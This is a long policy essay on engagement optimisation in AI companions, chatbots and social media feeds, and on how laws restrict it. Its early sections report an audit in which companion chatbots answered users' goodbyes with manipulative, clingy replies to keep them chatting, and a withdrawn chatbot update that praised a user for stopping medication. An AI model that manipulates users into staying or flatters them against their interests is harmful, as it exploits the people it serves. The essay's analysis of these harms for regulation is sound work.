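The paper's headline figure of a fourteenfold increase comes from the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. The most effective reply kept users in the app for about another 82 seconds.

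Curiosity explained why the hint worked, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely, in one case offering to reconnect "after 8:00 pm EST". A usage log would still record more engagement, as it does for the unwanted part of a session in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

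Participants in the experiment were paid and told when to say goodbye, so some may have felt obliged to reply to whatever came next. The effect on regular users could be larger, because people are more attached to a companion they have used for six months than to a stranger called Jessie. It could also be smaller, if regular users learn to ignore the pleading. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. A company might therefore drop these tactics if it judged its companion by return visits rather than minutes of use.

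The audit can't show that any company trained its companion to do this. Language models learn from novels and chat logs in which people beg each other to stay, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. A clingy farewell might come from training that rewards long conversations, from a character description or from imitation of the training text. Flourish's clean record suggests that a company can avoid the behaviour whatever its cause. It is easier to tell who wrote the fixed text in an app. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the notice that Character.AI showed to users who were deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

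### Dependence over weeks

Chatting for an extra minute after saying goodbye is a small harm. A larger worry is that people may come to rely on a chatbot in ways that damage the rest of their lives, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised study of 981 people in March 2025. They assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used ChatGPT more. The assigned modes and conversation types had smaller and mixed effects. For example, the voices seemed slightly better for people than text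 at moderate levels of use, but that advantage faded among the heaviest users.

Companions can also help. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to one relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In the study that supplied some of the farewell data, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Short sessions could relieve loneliness even if heavy use over a year caused harm, and a trial of one pattern of use would miss the effects of the other.

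For severe cases, researchers rely on what users report. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found three patterns: escapist role-play, attachment to a simulated companion, and an endless pursuit of information. Users described relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives, which are standard signs of behavioural addiction. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, the sample can't show how common it is. The findings do suggest that a rule covering only companions would miss some affected users, since the endless pursuit of information needs only a general chatbot.

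Shen and colleagues trace much of the attraction to chatbots giving people exactly what they want with almost no effort. If so, some compulsive use would continue even if every engagement objective were removed, because a better chatbot is also more tempting. Other researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is little evidence of lasting impairment. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to promote the addiction narrative, scapegoat sycophancy or regulate time limits. Ambrose prefers tools for parents, including controls that let them set time limits themselves.

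I think the doubters are right about the word and wrong if they conclude that nothing needs a rule.

 One can object to a companion that ignores a request to leave without calling anybody an addict.

### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. The same post said it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* likewise contrasts AI with social media built to maximise engagement. The company's internal target for daily active users doesn't strictly contradict these statements, because OpenAI had disowned time spent as an engagement signal but kept return visits.

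Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, permits them to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not from compulsion. It allows reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. This standard is better than counting minutes but harder to check, and outsiders know little about which usage figures Anthropic consults when it chooses between versions of Claude.

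The companion company Chai published its engagement objective and the gains it made. Replika advertises a companion "who cares", but the audit found manipulation in nearly a third of its farewells.

Advertising gives companies another reason to want long conversations, because longer conversations have room for more adverts. When OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to optimise for time spent. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would have no adverts, arguing that they would encourage longer and more frequent use. The farewell audit only loosely supports this argument. The three apps with adverts averaged 43% manipulative replies, compared with 29% for the two that had paid extras but no adverts. But Chai, which had adverts, had the lowest rate of the five. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to keep users, and five apps are too few to separate the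 effect of subscriptions from that of adverts.

Companies also find it difficult to keep such promises unilaterally. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, so only a rule that binds all of them can set a minimum standard. The finding that companions' needy farewells drive people away weakens this argument for the crudest tactics, but not for flattery, which users like.

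### What the rules for chatbots forbid

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what a chatbot does to a child, and seldom the goal its developer trained it for.

| Rule | Status | Main limits | Treatment of engagement objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed September 2026 | Features likely to create emotional dependence; reuse of a minor's past conversations | Indirect, through likely effects |
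| California AB 1064 | Vetoed 2025 | Companions foreseeably capable of listed harms to children | Barred where engagement overrides the safety guardrails |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026; main duties from July 2027 | Fourteen kinds of behaviour; default limits on memory, time and notifications | None |
| China's draft on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Obstructing a user who wants to leave, among others | Barred as a design goal where the aim is addiction or dependence |

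The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative AI. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), finds the ban of limited use against companions because it requires "significant harm", which often leaves out psychological harm. Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would fill part of the gap. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 covers both companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess the risk before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring it afterwards. Article 14 does not expressly address training, so a provider could keep rewarding long conversations in training as long as the resulting behaviour did not seem likely to create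 dependence.

California's AB 1064 came closer to restricting engagement objectives directly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including putting validation of a child's beliefs above accuracy or safety, and optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards. Companies could still have optimised for engagement if they left those safeguards intact. Industry groups objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this test. The objection has force, because it is much easier to show that a company took sensible precautions than that its chatbot could never produce a bad reply. The groups also argued that some answers should take a child's beliefs into account, as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have amounted to a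 total ban for minors.

SB 1119 therefore requires "reasonable measures". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's June 2026 draft defined sycophancy as validation with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". An inspector can judge that from a transcript, without asking what the company intended.

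The other listed behaviours include discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to feel emotion, expressing romantic interest and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, companies must also switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The bill became law on 10 September (CalMatters, 2026).

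A law that lists prohibited behaviours leaves gaps, and the farewell experiment shows where one might be. A companion that pleads that it needs the child is claiming an emotion, and one that complains about an early exit is discouraging a break. But the reply that kept people longest only mentioned having one more thing to say, and a prosecutor and a company could disagree about whether that discourages a break or is just conversation. If the law had instead barred companies from selecting replies because they prolong sessions, the wording would not matter, but someone would have to inspect the training and the launch tests.

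Under the signed text of SB 1119, there also appears to be a gap in the first half of 2027, when neither the old nor the new duties for known minors apply. The law repeals the duties that an earlier law, SB 243, imposed for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027.

China's draft would bar providers of human-like AI services from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It would also require emotional companions to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword. This second rule would cover every manipulative reply in the experiment, including the hint, and a regulator could test compliance in an afternoon. The ban on these design goals is harder to apply, since a company can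 say that it aimed to satisfy customers and that frequent use was a result.

Other proposals follow the European and Californian pattern. Whitford (2026) reports a July bill by two Democrats in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill, includes a finding that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, which would justify a time limit even for a child who is not dependent. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* reports that the British government plans to age-gate chatbots that simulate sexual relationships and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots for under-18s.

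### Attachment and dependence in two cases

Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday. It says it missed the child, promises to always be there and invites the child to come back whenever other people don't understand. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may stop looking for anyone else to talk to.

California's law would treat each sentence of this separately. With memory off, the companion could not mention yesterday's loneliness unless safety required it. If a parent had switched memory on, it could ask whether the child had sat with anyone at lunch today. It could not claim to have missed the child, and inviting the child to come back would probably count as encouraging emotional reliance. Under Article 14, the first problem is the memory itself. The proposal's safety exception would plainly cover a child who had mentioned suicide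 the night before. It is unclear whether the exception covers ordinary loneliness, and a companion that doesn't remember the previous conversation may greet a miserable child with a joke.

Neither approach measures how a companion affects the rest of a child's life, which is what separates attachment from dependence. The usage logs would be identical for a child who talks to a companion every evening and grows more confident with classmates and one who talks to it just as often and gives up on them. To tell the two apart, a company would have to ask children or parents about friendships and sleep, ideally in a holdout experiment in which a random group uses the companion without memory for some months. It would also have to be willing to remove a feature that raised return visits but reduced time with friends, which gives a company with an engagement objective a strong reason not to run the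 test.

In the second case, which looks more innocent, a company judges its AI tutor by lessons completed. This is still an engagement signal, but it seems much closer to what parents want than minutes of use. Suppose one version of the tutor gets pupils through five lessons a week, each worth two marks on a later test. Another version makes the lessons easier, so pupils finish eight a week, each worth one mark. If the company ships the easier version, lessons completed rise by 60%, but pupils spend more time to gain eight marks a week instead of ten.

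The rules for companions fit AI tutors badly. A tutor with a name and a friendly manner might fall under California's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether the system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Advice to practise fractions every day could then breach the ban on suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, although regular practice is good teaching. SB 1119 makes an exception to its memory rules for information that enables user preferences, including in educational settings, which may let a tutor remember that a pupil struggles with fractions. The European exception, as Roeingh describes it, covers only safety.

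Dependence on an AI tutor is easier to detect than dependence on an AI companion. If a pupil can solve problems with the tutor's hints but can't solve similar ones without them, the lessons have made the pupil reliant on the tutor, no matter how many the pupil has completed. The company can check for this by setting a short test with the tutor switched off.

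## Choosing the settings in which a restriction applies

A designated context is a setting in which a restriction on engagement objectives applies. A rule can define the context by user (anyone under 18), subject (posts about politics or health), service (news apps, school software, AI companions) or moment (an election, a war). Engagement ranking may do little harm when the posts are recipes or dog photos. Designating contexts lets a rule act where the evidence against engagement ranking is strongest, as it was for politics in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. But someone, usually with the help of software, has to decide whether each case falls inside the boundary, and will sometimes get it wrong.

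### Four kinds of boundary

Rules that apply only to certain users mostly cover minors, though the age limit varies from law to law. One reason for protecting minors is that they lack a safeguard online that they have offline. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri point out that people in a community usually stand between strangers and the young, the elderly or the vulnerable, whereas many platforms let anyone contact anyone. An age limit fails when the platform doesn't know the user's age. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth year gets the adult feed, and checks strict enough to prevent this require everyone to give up some privacy. Age is also a rough guide to who needs help, since a rule for minors does nothing for a 40-year-old who can't stop scrolling.

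A restriction may single out a subject because posts about it can harm people other than the reader. Someone who enjoys a false post about vaccines may skip a vaccination and infect a neighbour who never saw the post. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive categories such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. But people disagree about what is political, and a platform can apply such a restriction only by using software to classify an enormous number of posts.

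A restriction that covers a whole service needs no such sorting. The service may also have a purpose to judge it by, as a tutor does. But people use general services for the same purposes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who get news on Facebook has risen from 28% to 32% since 2021. A rule for news apps would therefore miss a great deal of news reading. Companies can also describe their services in ways that reduce their duties. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of platforms around the 2024 European elections, notes that Pinterest and LinkedIn repeatedly said their users did not come for politics. Both took less extensive new measures than other platforms, although they already limited political content.

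Restrictions that apply only at certain times suit harms that nobody can undo afterwards, such as a false claim on the eve of a vote. Since 2020, Meta has barred new political adverts in the final week of US campaigns, according to its *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024). Hutchinson's *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (2026) reported that the company planned a similar limit for the 2026 midterms. Platforms also keep "break the glass" measures for crises. Iyer, in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, describes these as often temporary design changes that add friction or privacy or reduce the rewards for engagement.

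Someone has to decide when a restriction applies, however, and so far the companies have done so themselves. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that at the end of 2019 Facebook sorted the world's countries into tiers for election protection, with Brazil, India and the United States at the top. Protection for elections elsewhere depended on the tier Facebook gave the country. Outsiders may not know that a restriction has begun. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that Facebook started limiting political content months before the 2020 US election and disclosed this only a week before the vote.

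### The proposal for sensitive contexts

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri propose that platforms stop optimising for certain engagement signals, such as comments, shares or time spent, in sensitive contexts. They are mainly concerned with conflicts that could become violent. They don't want platforms to suppress conflict itself, since democracies need it. They distinguish constructive conflict, in which opponents disagree about an issue but respect each other, from destructive conflict, in which each side comes to see the other as an immoral enemy.

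Platforms have mostly responded to violent conflict by removing posts that break their rules. According to the essay, this cannot be enough, because speech that leads to violence often breaks no rule. Crime reports, for example, can harden attitudes towards a minority, but people also need them to stay safe. A platform can't sensibly ban crime news, but it can stop treating frightened people's shares as a reason to give a crime report extra reach.

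The proposal singles out comments, shares and time spent because people often comment on, share or linger over posts they object to. Giving such posts more reach rewards publishers for provoking people. According to the essay, time spent may be impossible to use safely on sensitive subjects because it favours whatever grabs attention.

A restriction that begins with the first violence comes late, because in the models of conflict that the essay reviews, distrust grows, divisions between groups harden and moderates lose influence long before anyone is attacked. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want platforms to change how they ordinarily operate, audit which design choices reward division, and judge the results partly by surveys of hostility between groups.

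They leave open which contexts count as sensitive. Their test is whether engagement tends to reward divisive content in a given context, and someone would have to measure that before a regulator could list the sensitive contexts. They also object to content moderation because its errors can never be equal across languages, but the same objection applies to any restriction that relies on software to recognise political posts. Facebook had this problem when it tried something close to their proposal.

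### Facebook's restrictions from 2020 to 2025

Facebook repeatedly changed how it ranked political and health posts over five years. Some changes removed engagement signals from the ranking score, while others ranked a whole subject lower in the feed.

| Date | Change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Removed a prediction about resharing from the scores of civic and health posts | Signals |
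| February 2021 | Showed less political content to small groups of users in four countries | Subject |
| August 2021 | Expanded tests that cut the weight of predicted comments and shares on political posts | Signals |
| Late 2021 to June 2022 | Demoted posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible | Subject |
| July 2022 | Applied the cut in comment and share weights worldwide | Signals |
| April 2023 | Gave more weight to signals from user surveys and broke up runs of political posts | Both |
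| January 2025 | Began ranking political posts more like other posts and recommending more of them | Reversal |

In 2020, Facebook removed the prediction it had used to boost posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests of the removal on civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content.

A year later, Facebook staff working on violence in at-risk countries wanted to remove the prediction for posts on every subject. Their *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note from March 2021, credits the civic and health change with "proven effects on misinformation" but gives no figure. They wanted to go further because the software that recognised civic posts had poor coverage in many of these countries, so a restriction limited to those posts was weakest in some of the places where it mattered most. They proposed a month-long test of three measures that ignored the subject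 of a post: removing the prediction, slowing posts that were spreading fast, and demoting reshares of reshares. Versions of the third measure had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

In a separate test that month, Facebook changed how it ranked vaccine posts for more than 6,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines, choosing posts for trustworthiness instead of engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (2021) reports that these users saw nearly 12% less content with debunked claims and 8% more content from public health organisations. Because the test replaced engagement with trustworthiness, it doesn't show the effect of removing engagement alone. Facebook said it adopted many of the findings, but not until a month later, in the middle of the vaccine rollout.

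The change also didn't apply to the comments under the posts. Facebook's research had found that as many as 60% of comments on vaccine posts were hostile to vaccination or reluctant about it. The company's ability to detect such comments was "bad in English" and almost non-existent in other languages, according to an internal memo. A reader could see an accurate post from the World Health Organization with a long argument against vaccination directly below it.

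Facebook began its tests on political content after complaints that there was too much politics in the feed. *Political Content in Feeds*, a log of announcements by the Facebook product managers Stepanov and Gupta, describes trials in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. The trials exempted official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. By August 2021 the company was giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to the chance that a user would react badly to them. In surveys, people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable.

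In January 2025 Facebook changed course and announced that it would rank civic posts using engagement signals such as likes and views, according to the announcement quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*. In the quoted passage, the company doesn't say whether predicted comments and shares regained their old weight. Iyer asked at the time whether Meta would also undo changes that had protected people in places such as Ethiopia. Under Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, users can still choose how much politics they see. Since October 2026 they have also been able to add or remove interests by typing a request, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. These tools let users set their own limits on topics but don't change the ranking objective.

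### Removing signals and demoting a subject

In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the drawbacks of Facebook's campaign against politics in the feed. According to the article, which Election Law Blog excerpts, Zuckerberg and the board were tired of claims about political bias and censorship, and in late 2021 they chose the most drastic option on offer. Views of content from news publishers that Facebook considered high-quality, such as CNN and Fox News, then fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the change. An internal analysis described the cost of heavy demotion as "high and inefficient", according to The Washington Times (2023). Zuckerberg ended the heavy demotion by the end of June 2022, according to Washington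 Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

These drawbacks came from demoting whole subjects, which treats a careful report and a rant alike. Removing predicted comments and shares from the scores of political posts had very different results. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, citing the Journal's reporting, say that visits fell by 0.18%. Angry-face reactions to civic posts fell by more than half, and misinformation and bullying also declined. Nobody outside the company has repeated either measurement, and an angry-face count is a proxy for hostility, but the contrast is large. The Journal's findings on demoting subjects therefore don't prove that restricting engagement optimisation backfires.

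Removing signals can still demote a subject indirectly. Facebook itself said in July 2022 that putting less emphasis on comments and shares was an effective way to reduce the amount of political content people saw. The calm and provocative posts used earlier to explain ranking scores show why. Suppose both are political, and the platform stops counting comments and shares for political posts only:

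| Post | All signals | Likes only | Likes only, multiplied by 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm political post | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.235 |
| Provocative political post | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.141 |
| Holiday photo with the calm post's predictions | 0.235 | Rule does not apply: 0.235 | Rule does not apply: 0.235 |

The calm post now ranks above the provocative one, as intended, but both rank below the holiday photo, whose score still includes comments and shares. Multiplying the political scores by 2.35 returns the calm post to its old position without rewarding provocation. Stepanov and Gupta mention no such correction, and Facebook wanted less politics in the feed anyway. A lawmaker who wants political posts to be calmer but just as prominent would have to require a correction like this.

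*Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) argues for "recommendation floors", a guaranteed minimum reach for political posts that break no rules, so that citizens have a more equal chance of political influence. Such floors are compatible with removing engagement signals, even though they seem opposed to Facebook's policy. A platform could guarantee political posts a share of the feed and choose among them without counting comments or shares.

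Talaga and colleagues measured how far the visibility of news fell by comparing users' reactions to 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news organisations with reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as shops and sports leagues. Average reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the non-news pages rose. News organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate, so a shortage of news doesn't explain the fall.

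Reactions per post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 in the spring of 2022 and from 845 to 520 in mid-2023, two of the steepest drops. Heavy demotion and tests of the signal change overlapped in the first period, so the study can't show which one caused the drop. Heavy demotion had ended a year before the second drop. By then Facebook had cut the comment and share weights worldwide and begun to break up runs of political posts, so these gentler measures probably reduced the visibility of news too. The study covers only large national outlets and uses reactions as a stand-in for views.

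Talaga and colleagues' findings on quality seem to contradict the Journal's. Low-quality outlets attracted the most reactions before 2021 and then lost the most, until all outlets had similarly low numbers. The disagreement may be explained by the different periods and measures, since the Journal described views during one policy, while Talaga and colleagues counted reactions over several years, and a post can lose reactions faster than it loses readers. When Facebook ended its restrictions in 2025, reactions to news nearly doubled, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end in mid-February 2025, and the start of a new presidency may account for part of the rise.

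### Classifier errors at the boundary

Restricting a subject requires someone to define it. When Meta stopped recommending political posts from accounts users didn't follow on Instagram and Threads in 2024, it counted anything that mentioned governments, elections or social topics as political. A post about school meals might qualify. Cameron and colleagues report that Facebook staff also discussed what to do with "semi-political" material, such as a non-political post on the page of Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator.

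Political advertising gives the best evidence on errors, because platforms have had to identify it for years. During the 2018 US election campaign, researchers tried to place adverts that had nothing to do with the election, and Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of them, according to *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021). Google blocked none under its political policy, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was more accurate or wasn't enforcing the policy.

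Small error rates matter more when the subject is rare. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged 8% of non-political adverts at the usual threshold. The researchers chose a stricter threshold, which cut this to 1% but missed more political adverts. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 views of posts, of which 3% are political, roughly Facebook's estimate for its feed. It also assumes that the classifier catches 95% of political posts at the usual threshold and 70% at the stricter one, but these two figures are invented.

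| | Usual threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Political views caught | 285 | 210 |
| Political views missed | 15 | 90 |
| Non-political views wrongly flagged | 776 | 97 |
| Share of flagged views that are not political | 73% | 32% |

The harm from misclassifying a post depends on the restriction. A gardening post that the classifier mistakes for politics loses some reach if the platform only drops comments and shares from the score, but it almost disappears if the platform demotes politics as far as it can. A platform that applies a mild restriction can therefore use the looser threshold and catch more of the posts the restriction is meant to cover.

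Political posts that the classifier misses are a different problem, because publishers can try to avoid detection. In the earlier example, the provocative post scores 0.060 if the classifier recognises it as political and 0.600 if it doesn't. A publisher who learns to hide the politics behind a joke or a recipe therefore scores ten times as high as one who labels the post honestly.

Better software will reduce some of these errors. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Llama 3.3, a general language model, which sorted 97% of 500 test posts correctly. The researchers chose the test posts themselves, and half were political, so hard cases may have been rare. They then used the model on 187 million posts in English and Spanish, where the same 3% error rate would mean about 5.6 million mistakes. Newer models are stronger, but no model can settle a disagreement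 among people about what is political, and in such cases there may be no right answer for it to learn. *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (2021) found that classifiers were accurate on adverts that everyone called political but less accurate on those that only a few people did.

### A 15-year-old reading war news

Suppose a 15-year-old in France spends an hour each evening on a general video app, watching clips about a war in another country. A rule for news services wouldn't cover this because the app isn't one, nor would a rule for countries in conflict, because France is at peace. A rule based on the user's age or the subject of the clips could still cover it.

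An age rule works if the app has the user's correct age. It covers every clip, including silent drone footage that a caption-based classifier would miss. A subject rule works even if a teenager lied about their age, provided the classifier recognises the clip. Suppose the app has the correct age for 80% of its 15-year-olds and the classifier recognises 80% of war clips. Each rule alone misses 20% of the cases in which a 15-year-old is shown a war clip. If the errors are unrelated, a restriction that applies when either condition holds misses only 4%. It also changes war news for every adult and football clips for every 15-year-old whose age is known, which is acceptable for a mild restriction but hard to defend for a severe one.

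The choice of signals matters as much here as the boundary of the setting. Facebook's reduction in the ranking weight of comments and shares would do little on an app that ranks mainly by watch time. A teenager might watch footage of a bombed street for forty seconds, appalled, without commenting or sharing, and the app would record that time as interest. A useful restriction would stop the app from treating that time as a reason to show more such footage. It should not demote all content about the war, since the teenager may have family there or be writing a history essay.

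### A health question to a feed or a chatbot

A restriction on engagement optimisation for health topics has an unusually clear boundary when someone types "can I stop my antidepressants?" into a platform's search box, because the person has named the subject. Iyer treats ranking health search results for clicks as a known source of harm, and a platform could switch to another objective for that search alone. The boundary is harder to set for someone who never searches but lingers over videos about fasting. That person may be planning a diet or developing an eating disorder, and a classifier that recognises health videos doesn't distinguish between the two.

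Restricting engagement optimisation only for certain subjects works less well in a general chatbot than in a feed. A feed can use one set of weights for health posts and another for everything else. A chatbot usually answers every question with the same trained model, so what it learned from users who wanted poems or jokes affects how it talks about medication. Excluding health conversations from the thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update might not have stopped the model praising a user for coming off medication, because a model can learn to flatter people from conversations about any subject.

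A company could instead send health questions to a separately trained model, but these questions can come up in the middle of other conversations. Someone may spend an hour talking about a breakup, mention that they haven't slept for three days and then ask whether to double their pills. The chatbot would have to detect the change of subject and switch models without losing what the person had already said about their state of mind.

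For chatbots, it therefore makes more sense to restrict engagement objectives across the whole service and use health as a subject for testing. Before each release, the company would compare the old and new versions on health conversations, including long ones that start on another subject, and would not ship a version that gave worse advice, even if it brought more users back the next day.

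## How laws and bills restrict engagement ranking in feeds

Most rules on engagement ranking in feeds apply to one designated context, users under 16 or 18, but they place different demands on a platform. There are five kinds:

- A data limit restricts the information about a user that a feed may use to choose items.
- A feature ban prohibits a particular design, such as autoplay.
- An objective rule prohibits one goal for the ranking or requires another.
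- An effect duty requires a platform to prevent an outcome, such as compulsive use, and leaves the method to the platform.
- An opt-out right lets users switch off a system or a feature.

One law often combines several of these kinds of rule. The differences matter because a platform can obey one kind and continue the practice that worried lawmakers. For example, it can still rank by watch time after it stops using personal data, or by clicks after it removes autoplay.

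### Limits on the data a feed may use

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which became law in June 2024, bars social media platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. A feed counts as addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts, even partly, using "information associated with the user or the user's device". The definition does not depend on whether anyone becomes addicted or on what the feed maximises. It excludes settings the user has chosen, accounts the user has asked to see and search results.

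The Act also bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. It leaves the details of age checks and parental consent to the state attorney general, who issued rules in July 2026. The Act takes effect 180 days after the final rules, around the start of 2027.

California's SB 976, also from 2024, has nearly the same definition and the same parental consent requirement for under-18s. It adds a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds, which only a parent can lift. TikTok already sets a 60-minute daily default for under-18 accounts (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*), so the consent requirement is the bigger change for TikTok. Meta told a court in August 2026 that it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" if the law applied (MediaPost, 2026, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids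 Recommendation Restrictions*). Meta had a reason to exaggerate, since it was asking for the law to be blocked, but the definition does cover almost everything a modern feed recommends.

Neither law regulates the ranking objective. Once a parent has consented, a platform may maximise a 12-year-old's watch time as before. Without consent, it may still rank by anything that doesn't depend on the child, including how many minutes other people have spent watching each item.

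Data limits also restrict some feeds that parents would probably welcome. Suppose a platform uses a 14-year-old's record of lingering over dieting videos to show the child fewer of them. This is an "addictive feed" under both laws because the order depends on the child's past behaviour. If the child asked for fewer dieting videos, the platform could act on the request without consent. The platform would also need consent to rank posts by how worthwhile it predicts the child would later say they were, because those predictions would draw on the child's history.

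### Bans on features

California went further in September 2026 with AB 1709, part of a package of 13 bills, which bars personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*. The autoplay ban restricts a feature, while the ban on personalised feeds is a data limit, and is stricter than SB 976 because that law lets parents consent. Only the state can enforce AB 1709, Rijo (2026) reports in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged the law in federal court, and Calvert (2026) supports their challenge in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*.

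The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), published on 17 September 2026, lists more features. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree before it becomes law.

Most press coverage of the EU KIDS Act has focused on its age limits for accounts, which Rijo (2026) sets out in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. Children could open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms from the age of 15. At 13 and 14, they could use an account for up to an hour a day if a parent or guardian set it up and supervised it. Younger children could not have accounts, but a guardian could give them access to a video service made for their age group, with recommendations switched off.

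The limit of 15 applies to any service with at least one of five characteristics:

- livestreaming to an open audience
- contact with people outside the user's existing connections
- recommendations based on profiling
- recommendations of posts or people from outside those connections
- features that encourage uninterrupted use, reward interaction or prompt users to come back.

Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every large platform today has at least one of the five design features that trigger the age limit. A service that removed all five could accept younger children, so the age limit also gives companies a reason to change their designs, although few would think it worthwhile.

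The proposal's design duties matter more for ranking. They cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. A provider must apply them to every user unless it has established that the user is over 18. They also protect people who watch without an account, as many do on YouTube. Non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities are exempt. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp are not social networks under the definition that the proposal borrows. Dreyer finds this odd because strangers often contact children on these apps.

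Article 9 deals with addictive design. Social media and video platforms must not operate in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use" by minors, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. The article then names examples:

- autoplay, and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications that pull minors back to the service
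- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose a benefit, such as streaks.

The general wording at the start of Article 9 covers more than the features it lists. "Intended" covers a company that tried to increase excessive use and failed, and "likely" covers one that never considered whether its product would increase it. Article 9 therefore restricts both companies' objectives and their products' effects, and the feature list makes easy cases quicker to decide.

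### Rules about the objective

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* is a template for US state legislatures, with no legal force of its own. Under Section 5, a recommender that uses personal data must be "configured, by default, to maximize one or more long-term user value metrics". A separate section applies the same duty to recommenders used by minors, with metrics that suit them. Users may choose another setting.

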